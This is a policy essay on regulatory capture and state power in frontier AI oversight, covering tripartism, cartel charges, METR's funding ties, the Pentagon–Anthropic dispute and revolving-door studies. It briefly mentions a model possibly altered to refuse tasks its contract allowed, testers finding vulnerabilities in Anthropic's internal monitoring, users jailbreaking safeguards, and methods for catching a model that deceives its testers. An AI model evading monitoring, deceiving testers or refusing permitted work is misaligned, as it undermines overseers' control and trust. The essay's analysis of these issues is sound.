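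Ayres and Braithwaite call the change from fighting to cooperation "efficient capture". It doesn't count as capture under the definition that Wei and colleagues use, because the public gains. But nobody can set an official's sympathy at 30 percent and keep it there. With other payoffs, growing sympathy leads the agency to tolerate cheating before it stops harassing honest firms. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that professional pride will help, if officials look down on colleagues who are unreasonable or who sell out, but they don't rely on it and bring in an outsider.

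### Tripartism

Their proposal, first published in 1991, is tripartism, which gives a public interest group three rights. The group can see all the information the regulator has. It can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm. And it can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator if it thinks the regulator has let the firm off.

Workplace safety is their simplest example. The workers elect a safety representative, who walks around with the inspector, asks questions at the final meeting and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case. Most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws in roughly this way.

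When public interest groups can prosecute, a friendly regulator alone can no longer protect a firm that evades the rules. Suppose undisturbed evasion saves the firm $1 million, and winning over each overseer costs $400,000. The firm gains $600,000 if it has to win over only the agency, and $200,000 if it also has to win over one public interest group. With two such groups, it would lose money. Laffont and Tirole wanted to reduce what an official's silence is worth to the firm, whereas tripartism makes the firm buy the silence of everyone who can prosecute. Some activists won't sell theirs at any price, and if even one of them can prosecute, the firm's spending on the others is wasted.

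The group could also help an official who is honest but weak. Ayres and Braithwaite suspect that many regulators go easy on firms simply because they want a quiet life. When a group is involved, going easy on the firm leads to a quarrel with the group. A regulator who does decide to punish can tell the firm that the group would have gone to court anyway, which helps the regulator and the firm stay on good terms.

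### Who watches the group?

A group that negotiates with the same company for years may itself be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite want to make the group's role contestable, so that its members can vote out their representative and another group can replace it. They compare this to a market whose only seller keeps prices low because a competitor could easily enter. They don't want to appoint another guardian to watch the group, because that guardian would need watching too. Most members can ignore the reports most of the time, as long as a few read them and object when something looks wrong.

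This reply holds when members and rivals can see the deals, but in AI they often won't be able to. If a test shows how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, no group can safely send the details to thousands of members, so the members would have trouble telling whether their representative had given in. In the simplest version of tripartism, the state may choose the group, and a government that wants to protect its partnership with a developer might choose one that rarely complains.

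The group may also have interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this, and even suggest that an association of car rental firms could defend the public's interest in reliable cars. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review of their proposals, objects that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, so the proposals are unlikely to serve the general welfare. The objection has some force, because a group with ties to one AI developer could use its right to prosecute to hurt that developer's competitors.

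Companies are more likely to fear a group that is too zealous. Some groups raise more money from a fight than from a settlement, and they might punish firms that comply. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that groups often behave like this because regulators shut them out. A group with no information can't tell an honest firm from a cheat. In Scholz's game it does better to punish, because punishing removes another 25 tons whether or not the firm is honest. Once the group has the information and expects to meet the firm again, it can play tit for tat like the regulator. If it still goes to court without good reason, it has to convince a judge.

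Even a group's extreme demands may bring a settlement closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires 100 units of safety, the firm offers 80, and the regulator settles for 90. If a group then demands 120, splitting the difference between its demand and the firm's offer gives 100. The result would be further from the legal requirement than the original settlement only if the group demanded more than 140. This assumes that the group has as much bargaining power as the firm, which Ayres and Braithwaite themselves think unlikely.

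They worry more about groups that are weak, disorganized or apathetic than about zealots, partly because of field studies of workplace safety. They want the state to pay for experts whom the group can hire, because a legal right is of little use to people who can't follow the technical discussion. They say tripartism will not work where the weaker party has neither power nor information of its own. In frontier AI, a group would need people who can judge whether a developer's tests are any good, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

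### The argument for closeness in AI

In *Debatable*, published by the news site Semafor in April 2026, Chalfant (2026) collected three short statements on how much influence AI companies should have over AI rules. In one, Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that officials know so little about AI that they "often don't know what questions to ask". He said companies have special knowledge of what their models can do and how well the tests work, and that rules that ignore this knowledge would fail or even cause harm. He wants the government to close the knowledge gap but expects this to take time. He also complained that campaign money and the revolving door had destroyed the trust that government and companies need to cooperate.

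Nathan Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that the state could regulate AI while keeping its distance from developers. He expects rules written without developers to be outdated immediately, though he also wants academics, analysts and voters to take part. Leamer runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry in elections. The industry would benefit from his argument whether or not it is true.

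Chilukuri's version is stronger, and Braithwaite's examples from mines and nursing homes help show why. A formal demand for documents only gets answers to the questions officials thought to ask. The safety director who took the inspector aside volunteered information that nobody had asked for. An engineer who has seen a model do something strange might tell a tester she knows and trusts, but probably not a stranger with a legal notice.

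But neither man mentioned that Ayres and Braithwaite also require a credible penalty and an outsider who can go to court. The White House Accord lacks both. Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for enforcing laws that a legislature has already passed. The United States has few such laws for frontier AI, so it is often unclear what would count as evasion, and the companies are helping to decide.

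Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, objects to this. His statement appeared before the other two, but it contains an answer to them. He argued that companies exist to enrich their shareholders, and that nobody should mistake them for servants of the public interest. In his view, the government should collect as much information from them as it can, but they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author".

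Like Chilukuri, Hauser wants informed officials. He wants them to take the companies' information and write the rules themselves. This seems right for test results and incident reports, which officials can demand without letting the companies draft laws. It is harder when officials need a company's judgment, for instance on whether a test is worth running, because the company's interests may bias its advice and officials need their own experts to notice. Collecting the information also requires legal power, which CAISSI lacks.

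## The case that safety rules protect the largest developers

Some critics don't want any agency to have such power. They expect safety rules to create a government-backed cartel, in which the biggest developers accept oversight because it keeps smaller rivals out. The best-known proponents include the venture capitalists David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Both have an interest in the argument because they invest in startups, though that doesn't make it wrong.

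### A fixed bill and two revenues

Suppose a law makes every developer hire an outside auditor and document its tests, at a cost of $10 million a year regardless of size. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 20 percent for a startup with $50 million. The startup has to raise its prices, cut its research or find investors to cover the bill. The large developer may profit from the law if the customers it wins from struggling startups are worth more than $10 million.

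Licensing imposes delay as well as cost. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a plan for a body modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. He attributed the idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses, because he expected models to queue for approval. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits. A startup with nothing else to sell would lose $30 million in a six-month queue if it spends $5 million a month.

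Nobody knows what a required audit would cost. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, which few startups could afford, but no law requires companies to spend that much, and a small company would have fewer systems to check.

Safety rules can protect large developers even when those developers sincerely believe AI is dangerous. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and they make it respectable to support rules that also suit large developers. Some people may be both Baptists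 and bootleggers. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". If he is right, the rules they support could still hurt their competitors.

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf's paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to being exploited by powerful incumbents for economic or political advantage. This is a reason to examine who would gain from a rule, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is a pretext.

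### Exemptions and open models

Lawmakers can answer the fixed-cost argument by exempting small companies. California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency law signed in 2025, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the $10 million cost fell only on companies above that revenue threshold, the startup would pay nothing, and no company would pay more than 2 percent of its revenue.

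After Anthropic backed the California law, Sacks accused it of "fear-mongering" and pursuing a regulatory capture strategy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. If the law mainly protected large developers, more of them should have wanted it.

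Exemptions can cover fewer companies over time, though. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a threshold based on a model's characteristics stays fixed while the technology advances. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and companies lawmakers never meant to cover will pass the threshold. Ball would regulate large firms as a whole instead of individual models. A revenue threshold already comes close to this.

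No revenue threshold would help a large company that publishes open models, which anyone can download and run. Some safety duties are nearly impossible for such a company to meet. Ball notes that the company often can't monitor how people use its models, and that users can remove the safeguards. A law that required monitoring could therefore end open releases without mentioning them, and Meta couldn't pay its way into compliance despite its enormous profits.

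Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Meta had an obvious stake in the matter, but the conflict between monitoring and open models would remain even if every study were sound. Lawmakers have to decide whether a given open model is dangerous enough to justify losing the competition it provides.

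### The cartel charge of September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei urged the leading developers to slow down together and accept embedded evaluators. He also wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them, because American antitrust law forbids most agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Customers usually pay more and get less under such agreements, which is why the law forbids them.

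Sacks replied on September 13 in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most advanced AI and could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also argued that slowing down was good business, since customers already preferred predictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to lawsuits.

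Either company could pause alone, but it would probably lose customers to the other. Two companies that feared their models would therefore want to pause together, but so would two companies that only wanted to spend less and keep prices up, so the request for talks is weak evidence of either motive. Sacks told the companies that the easiest course was "to agree not to build" superintelligence. Such an agreement might well break antitrust law, and the companies would then need the exemption he told them to stop asking for.

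Ball sees a more limited need for a go-between. He thinks developers need a government or private body through which to share safety research, because sharing it directly may cause antitrust problems. The cartel charge is far stronger against agreements on release dates, which require developers to sell less, than against sharing a method for catching a model that deceives its testers, which doesn't.

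The critics also describe the market differently. Sacks sees a duopoly, and points out that the two companies themselves claim their lead is widening. The R Street Institute sees five or six companies taking turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and says that quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. It argues that this competition gives the leaders a motive to seek protection, which they would need less if Sacks is right about the duopoly.

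A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress may not fit the charge very well either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, objects to the leaked draft. Calvin says it would override significant parts of state law and seems to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a developer's systems. If he is right, a company that wanted a regulator to hold up its rivals would be unlikely to propose it. The draft might still be an attempt at capture, but through weak rules.

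Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, repeated Sacks's charge in a Townhall column that he said Anthropic's model, Claude, had written with only a few edits from him. The column criticizes Amodei's essay for leaving out product liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. According to the column, an audit costs a small company as much as a large one, while liability grows with what the product does. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) defends a broader version of this idea, arguing that judges should apply existing contract, fraud and injury law to new technologies because large technology companies are likely to shape any statute written specifically for those technologies.

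General law would be harder for a few developers to shape in their favor. But courts usually award compensation only after the harm is done, and a startup with $50 million in revenue couldn't pay for $1 billion in damage from a cyberattack. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore restrain the startup less than it restrains Google.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

Amodei had suggested METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an evaluator. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and reviews developers' safety claims. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

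The charge about staff is accurate but not specific to Anthropic. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and her team includes former employees of both companies and of Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments had become so complex that METR needed people who might otherwise work for the developers. These shared backgrounds might make METR friendlier to established companies in general, but they give it no clear reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

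METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't take donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This wording doesn't cover investors in those developers, and one such investor can be traced through METR's list of supporters.

The list includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs the giving of the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Erickson's column. Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to amuseonx's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that sides with Sacks. (The column says the round was led by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whom the newsletter lists only as a participant.) So Sacks was right that METR has a financial tie to an Anthropic investor. METR's *Updates*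 announced in August 2026 that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it is harder to say how much the tie matters because the list of supporters doesn't give the size of each donor's contribution.

Claims about Moskovitz's money have weaker support. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a widely read post in which the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two organizations that support METR, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not check the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving denied that his organization had received the shares. The American Conservative makes a similar claim about Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving's former name. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's list doesn't name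 any of these organizations, but it ends with "many others", so their absence proves little.

METR's published work offers another way to judge its independence. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar findings about OpenAI. Thezvi notes that METR also questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low. An organization that existed to shield Anthropic probably wouldn't publish such criticism, but METR might still be too gentle on the most important questions. Evaluators with different donors could repeat some of the reviews to see whether they reach the same conclusions.

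### A task force that is supposed to prevent capture

The Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly lists regulatory capture among the things to prevent. *Ο Τραμπ διόρισε τον Τζέι Κλέιτον «τσάρο» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στις ΗΠΑ*, a To Thema Online article summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the Force is to respond to threats from AI while avoiding both excessive regulation and capture that would harm innovation and competition. It describes capture as letting some companies set the rules and work together to keep their advantage over others.

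Sacks uses "regulatory capture" in this sense, which leaves out cases where an industry wins rules too weak to protect the public. Most of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. But the interviews took place long before the proposals Sacks attacked, and the sample included no startup founders or investors, who would be the first to complain about a barrier. The experts' answers are a reason to watch for weak rules as well as for the barriers that worry Sacks. A task force that plans to leave most risk management to the industry could follow the reported clause and still be captured.

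### Telling a barrier from a safeguard

Most safety rules burden small companies more than large ones, so an unequal burden doesn't by itself show capture. A critic also has to show that the public could get the same protection with less damage to competition. Suppose a $1 million audit finds as many serious flaws as a $10 million one. If a large developer knew this and still lobbied for the expensive audit, the extra $9 million would be a barrier to entry. But if the cheaper audit misses flaws that could lead to a major cyberattack, the extra $9 million may be worth paying even if some startups fail.

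Lobbying records and early drafts of a bill could help test this charge by showing who asked for the costly version and who opposed exemptions for small firms. An agency's decisions would also be evidence. Erickson's column mentions the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. If an AI licensing agency kept rejecting newcomers while approving established developers with similar test results, the charge would be hard to deny.

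The United States has no licensing agency for frontier models, so nobody can check such a record yet. Two of the government's harshest measures against a developer in 2026, the export controls on Mythos and Fable and the Pentagon's supply chain designation, were both imposed on Anthropic, the company said to benefit from the cartel. California's law may eventually provide better evidence. Researchers could look for companies that keep their revenue just under $500 million to avoid its heavier duties, and compare what those companies save with what disclosures from companies above the threshold reveal about dangerous models.

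## The case that the state gains too much power over developers

Other critics worry mainly about what officials can do to developers. If an official can cancel a contract, block a model or delay a release, every company has a reason to keep that official happy. The government's testers depend on the same officials for their jobs and budgets. On this view, a close partnership ends in oversight that serves whoever holds office. The main evidence is a series of events in 2026, most of them involving Anthropic.

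### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of American citizens. The department then invoked a rarely used security law, although, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

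According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth took three actions against Anthropic on February 27 and March 3. They designated the company a supply chain risk, which means, roughly, that someone could tamper with its product and endanger national security. They told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

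Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's record "slim" and struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

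On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority found "ample support" for it and held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the department thought its contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

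The two rulings can be reconciled, because an official can have a reasonable worry about a supplier and also want to punish it. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the worry the court accepted was broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. Every developer trains its models and can update them, so Anthropic differed from the others in its restrictions and the dispute over them.

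Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's argument that the ruling makes a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" apply presumptively to every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on November 18 to refuse. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not stop other agencies from buying Claude. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

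Other officials kept dealing with the company throughout. In April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to meet Dario Amodei about Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026). By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using an early version of the model. These dealings show that the designation was a poor guide to how dangerous the government as a whole thought Anthropic was. The Pentagon's worry may still have been sincere, since an intelligence agency may have its own ways of controlling a risky product.

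### A director for four days

The dispute soon affected the testers at CAISI. In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became its director. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic.

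The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Sources told Mitchell that the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through onboarding.

Someone who fears capture by industry might also have wanted Burns removed, because he would have had to test his former employer. But a rule against such hires would have blocked his appointment before he started, and it would also apply to former OpenAI staff. If the Post's sources are right, officials objected specifically to one company, with which they were fighting. Researchers considering the job now have to ask which developers will be out of favor next year.

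### Two blocked models and a delayed one

In June the administration turned its attention to Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) bases its account mostly on unnamed officials and people close to the company. The White House had already threatened export controls after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew that access without needing the threat.

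On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, worried that users could get around the two models' safeguards. The next night the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline entirely.

Officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the weakness and had failed to "honor" the president's recent executive order, although the administration describes that order as voluntary. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Much of the officials' anger was about how the company dealt with them. They complained that it couldn't communicate and had enlisted a security expert they saw as a "radical Democrat". One source thought "an attitude fix" might be enough to settle the dispute and leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

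CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access. After nearly three weeks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, saying the company had dealt with the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

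A government has good reason to step in if users can remove the safeguards from a model that can carry out cyberattacks. But nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government acted. A source told Axios (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*) that a shared standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much the decision was based on the flaw and how much on the company's attitude.

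OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process that summer. The administration delayed the model and negotiated with the company, which then announced a wide release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a very productive process". Transformer describes the result as an approval, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. A company that loses out under such an arrangement has little to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic could at least make the Pentagon explain its reasons to a judge.

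The difference between Anthropic's ban and OpenAI's approval does not by itself show favoritism. Both companies' safety documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in their models, but those lists alone don't show that the flaws were equally serious. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to be more careful.

### Testers and prosecutors move toward the White House

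Over the same months the White House took more control of CAISI, and in June it told the center to stop publishing its model assessments. Some officials took this as a sign that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted more say over testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the official reason as poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

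Critics quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* also worry about the informal reporting to a White House office that two former officials described in November. They fear that someone could now alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. The story gives no example of this, though one would be hard to find because informal arrangements leave few records.

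The Justice Department has also centralized its AI cases. In a memo of October 13, Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate them. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The law firm Bracewell notes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the memo doesn't expressly require approval, but the firm expects the notices to slow cases and give companies' lawyers another way to approach the department. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, the memo says the process should not slow cases, and prosecutors can skip it in an emergency.

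Some coordination is sensible, if only to keep two offices from unknowingly pursuing the same company. But this task force is also the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and it advises on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". It absorbed a body that, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the department set up in January to challenge state AI laws, in consultation with David Sacks. An office with these duties can now ask to hear about a case against a developer before anyone files charges.

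### Why favor is different from capture

A president who punishes a critic can harm the public even if the industry had no part in it, so such punishment need not be regulatory capture. Capture by industry should make oversight lenient toward developers in general, whereas political favor should lead officials to treat two companies with the same flaw differently, depending on whom the companies have pleased. Oversight in 2026 looks uneven, but Anthropic was the target nearly every time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the company's politics from that of its conduct.

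Excessive state power and regulatory capture can each make the other worse. Suppose an official can delay a release for ten weeks, and each week costs the developer $20 million. The company would spend up to $200 million to avoid the delay, even if its model is safe. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company pays an official to keep quiet about a flaw, but here a company with nothing to hide has to pay too. If the law fixed the test and the deadline, the official's goodwill would be worth very little, and hardly any company would try to win it.

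Companies court the president. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an openly hostile article, lists Google's adoption of the name "Gulf of America", Meta's retreat from diversity programs and fact-checking, and donations to the president's ballroom. These examples suggest that companies think his favor is worth having, though they don't show that any company received a softer test in return. A company that has his favor can ask for lenient oversight, and he may agree because he wants to keep a useful ally.

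Companies can also use such an official against each other. Jassy's call may have been sincere, and Amazon may have found a real danger. But if one phone call can help take a competitor's product off the market within two days, other executives may make similar calls to hurt their competitors.

This may explain why OpenAI and other companies argued in June for preserving CAISI's power. A developer might prefer a test it can prepare for over a cabinet secretary's unpredictable decisions. The companies might also have good relations with the center's staff, as people who fear industry capture would suspect.

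Avoiding close ties with the government would not have fully protected Anthropic. The Pentagon could hurt the company partly because the military and its contractors were customers, but the government can impose export controls even on a developer that has never sold it anything. The wider problem is that officials have discretion without clear rules. This complicates the case for responsive regulation, which relies on officials to decide when to escalate.

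### The reply that elected leaders should be in charge

Voters can remove a president but not a developer's chief executive or a technical expert at NIST, so it seems right that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how much risk the country takes with a new technology. The appeals court reasoned similarly. It held that balancing such risks was part of Hegseth's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier that takes on critical military work and then keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

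Closeness to the White House could also help the testers, because even an independent center can't protect anyone if nobody in power listens to it. Some people told the Associated Press that it might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The British institute's reach inside government gives this hope some support.

This is a good argument for letting elected leaders choose which dangers to test for and how to respond to the results, but a weak one for letting them shape the results, because whether users can jailbreak a model is a question of fact. It also doesn't justify punishing a company for its opinions, which Lin found the government had done. A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, and Transformer expects this to shield the center somewhat from political pressure. The president could still overrule the center's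 advice but would find it harder to get rid of the center.

### Where the four views part

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about facts, and other industries have longer records on them than AI does. The views disagree about whether officials who come from a company, or hope to join one, go easier on it or are better at finding what it hides. They also disagree about whether a company understates the danger when its overseer relies on its risk models, computing and expertise. Another dispute is whether an agency with a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police it, can police it properly. Talk of a race with a foreign rival may or may not make officials overlook risks. Secrecy may protect dangerous information, or it may mostly protect companies and agencies from embarrassment. An outside group with real access might hold both to account, unless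 it is captured too.

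## Do people who move between government and industry change what overseers do?

Suppose a government tester finds a flaw in a new AI model and hopes to work for its developer in a year or two. She might play down the flaw to win the company's favor. She might instead pursue it hard to show the company her skill. Or she might recommend a testing procedure so complicated that the company will later need someone like her to explain it.

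Researchers have argued for each of these effects. Which is most common probably depends on why companies hire former officials. Officials have a reason to become good at their jobs if companies want people who understand the rules and can spot problems, but they have a reason to be agreeable if companies want people with friends at the agency.

The predictions differ enough to be tested. If officials do favors for future employers, an official should treat the company that later hires her better than she treats other companies. If officials enforce hard to show their skill, those who leave for industry should have been tougher than the colleagues who stayed. If they profit from complicated rules, more of them should leave for industry when the rules become more demanding. But an official can be tough on most companies and gentle with the one she wants to join, so evidence for one prediction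 doesn't refute the others.

### Favors at the patent office

The clearest statistical evidence of favors comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A single examiner, often junior, decides whether to grant a patent, and busy supervisors mostly approve the decision with little scrutiny. Inventors usually hire law firms to handle their applications, and these firms also hire examiners. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start at $160,000.

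*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and matched the examiners who left to the firms that hired them. Within each specialist unit, the patent office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy ones from firms they like. Examiners approved 63 percent of applications on average, and approved those from their future employers 11.9 percentage points more often than other applications. When Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, and allowed for some firms doing better with every examiner, the gap was still 8.5 points.

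Several further results make it less likely that examiners simply admired certain firms' work, and for that reason both approved their applications and wanted jobs there. Examiners were about 5 points more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, even though those firms never hired them. The favoritism toward future employers averaged 16 points in years when private employers were hiring briskly and 7.4 points in years when they weren't. Examiners who later left the office were more generous to firms near their old colleges, where they tended to find work, but examiners who stayed showed no such pattern.

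The favors seem to have let weaker patents through. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from other patents, a common measure of quality. But the other patents that departing examiners granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners may have been good at their jobs but made exceptions for a few firms.

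Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that none of this requires a secret deal, because an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a job. They do not recommend banning such moves, because the prospect of a law firm job may attract talented people to the office and make them work harder there.

### Tough lawyers at the SEC

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, lawyers who left seem to have been tougher enforcers than those who stayed. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over false accounting that the agency brought between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The paper measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for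 criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

When a case involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won more than the others. Their cases were no more or less likely to lead to criminal proceedings or to charges against the chief executive. The pattern was stronger among lawyers who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a median amount of such work, those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

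Perhaps the best lawyers won more and also got the best job offers. The researchers tried to control for ability using whether a lawyer had gone to an Ivy League law school, how long he had worked at the SEC and how likely he was to leave, and the results held up. Even if ability did explain the results, the departing lawyers would still have been the ones who enforced hardest.

Some evidence also suggested favors. Lawyers who later joined specialist firms obtained weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. In both cases, a lawyer's connections might be worth more to the firm than his courtroom record.

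The study could only examine cases that the SEC had already filed. An SEC lawyer might also do someone a favor by dropping an investigation before filing charges, but the SEC doesn't release data on companies it investigated and didn't charge. The study looked for indirect signs of this by separating out cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop. It found no difference, but this is a rough test. Someone at a center that tests AI models might similarly do a developer a favor by leaving out a test.

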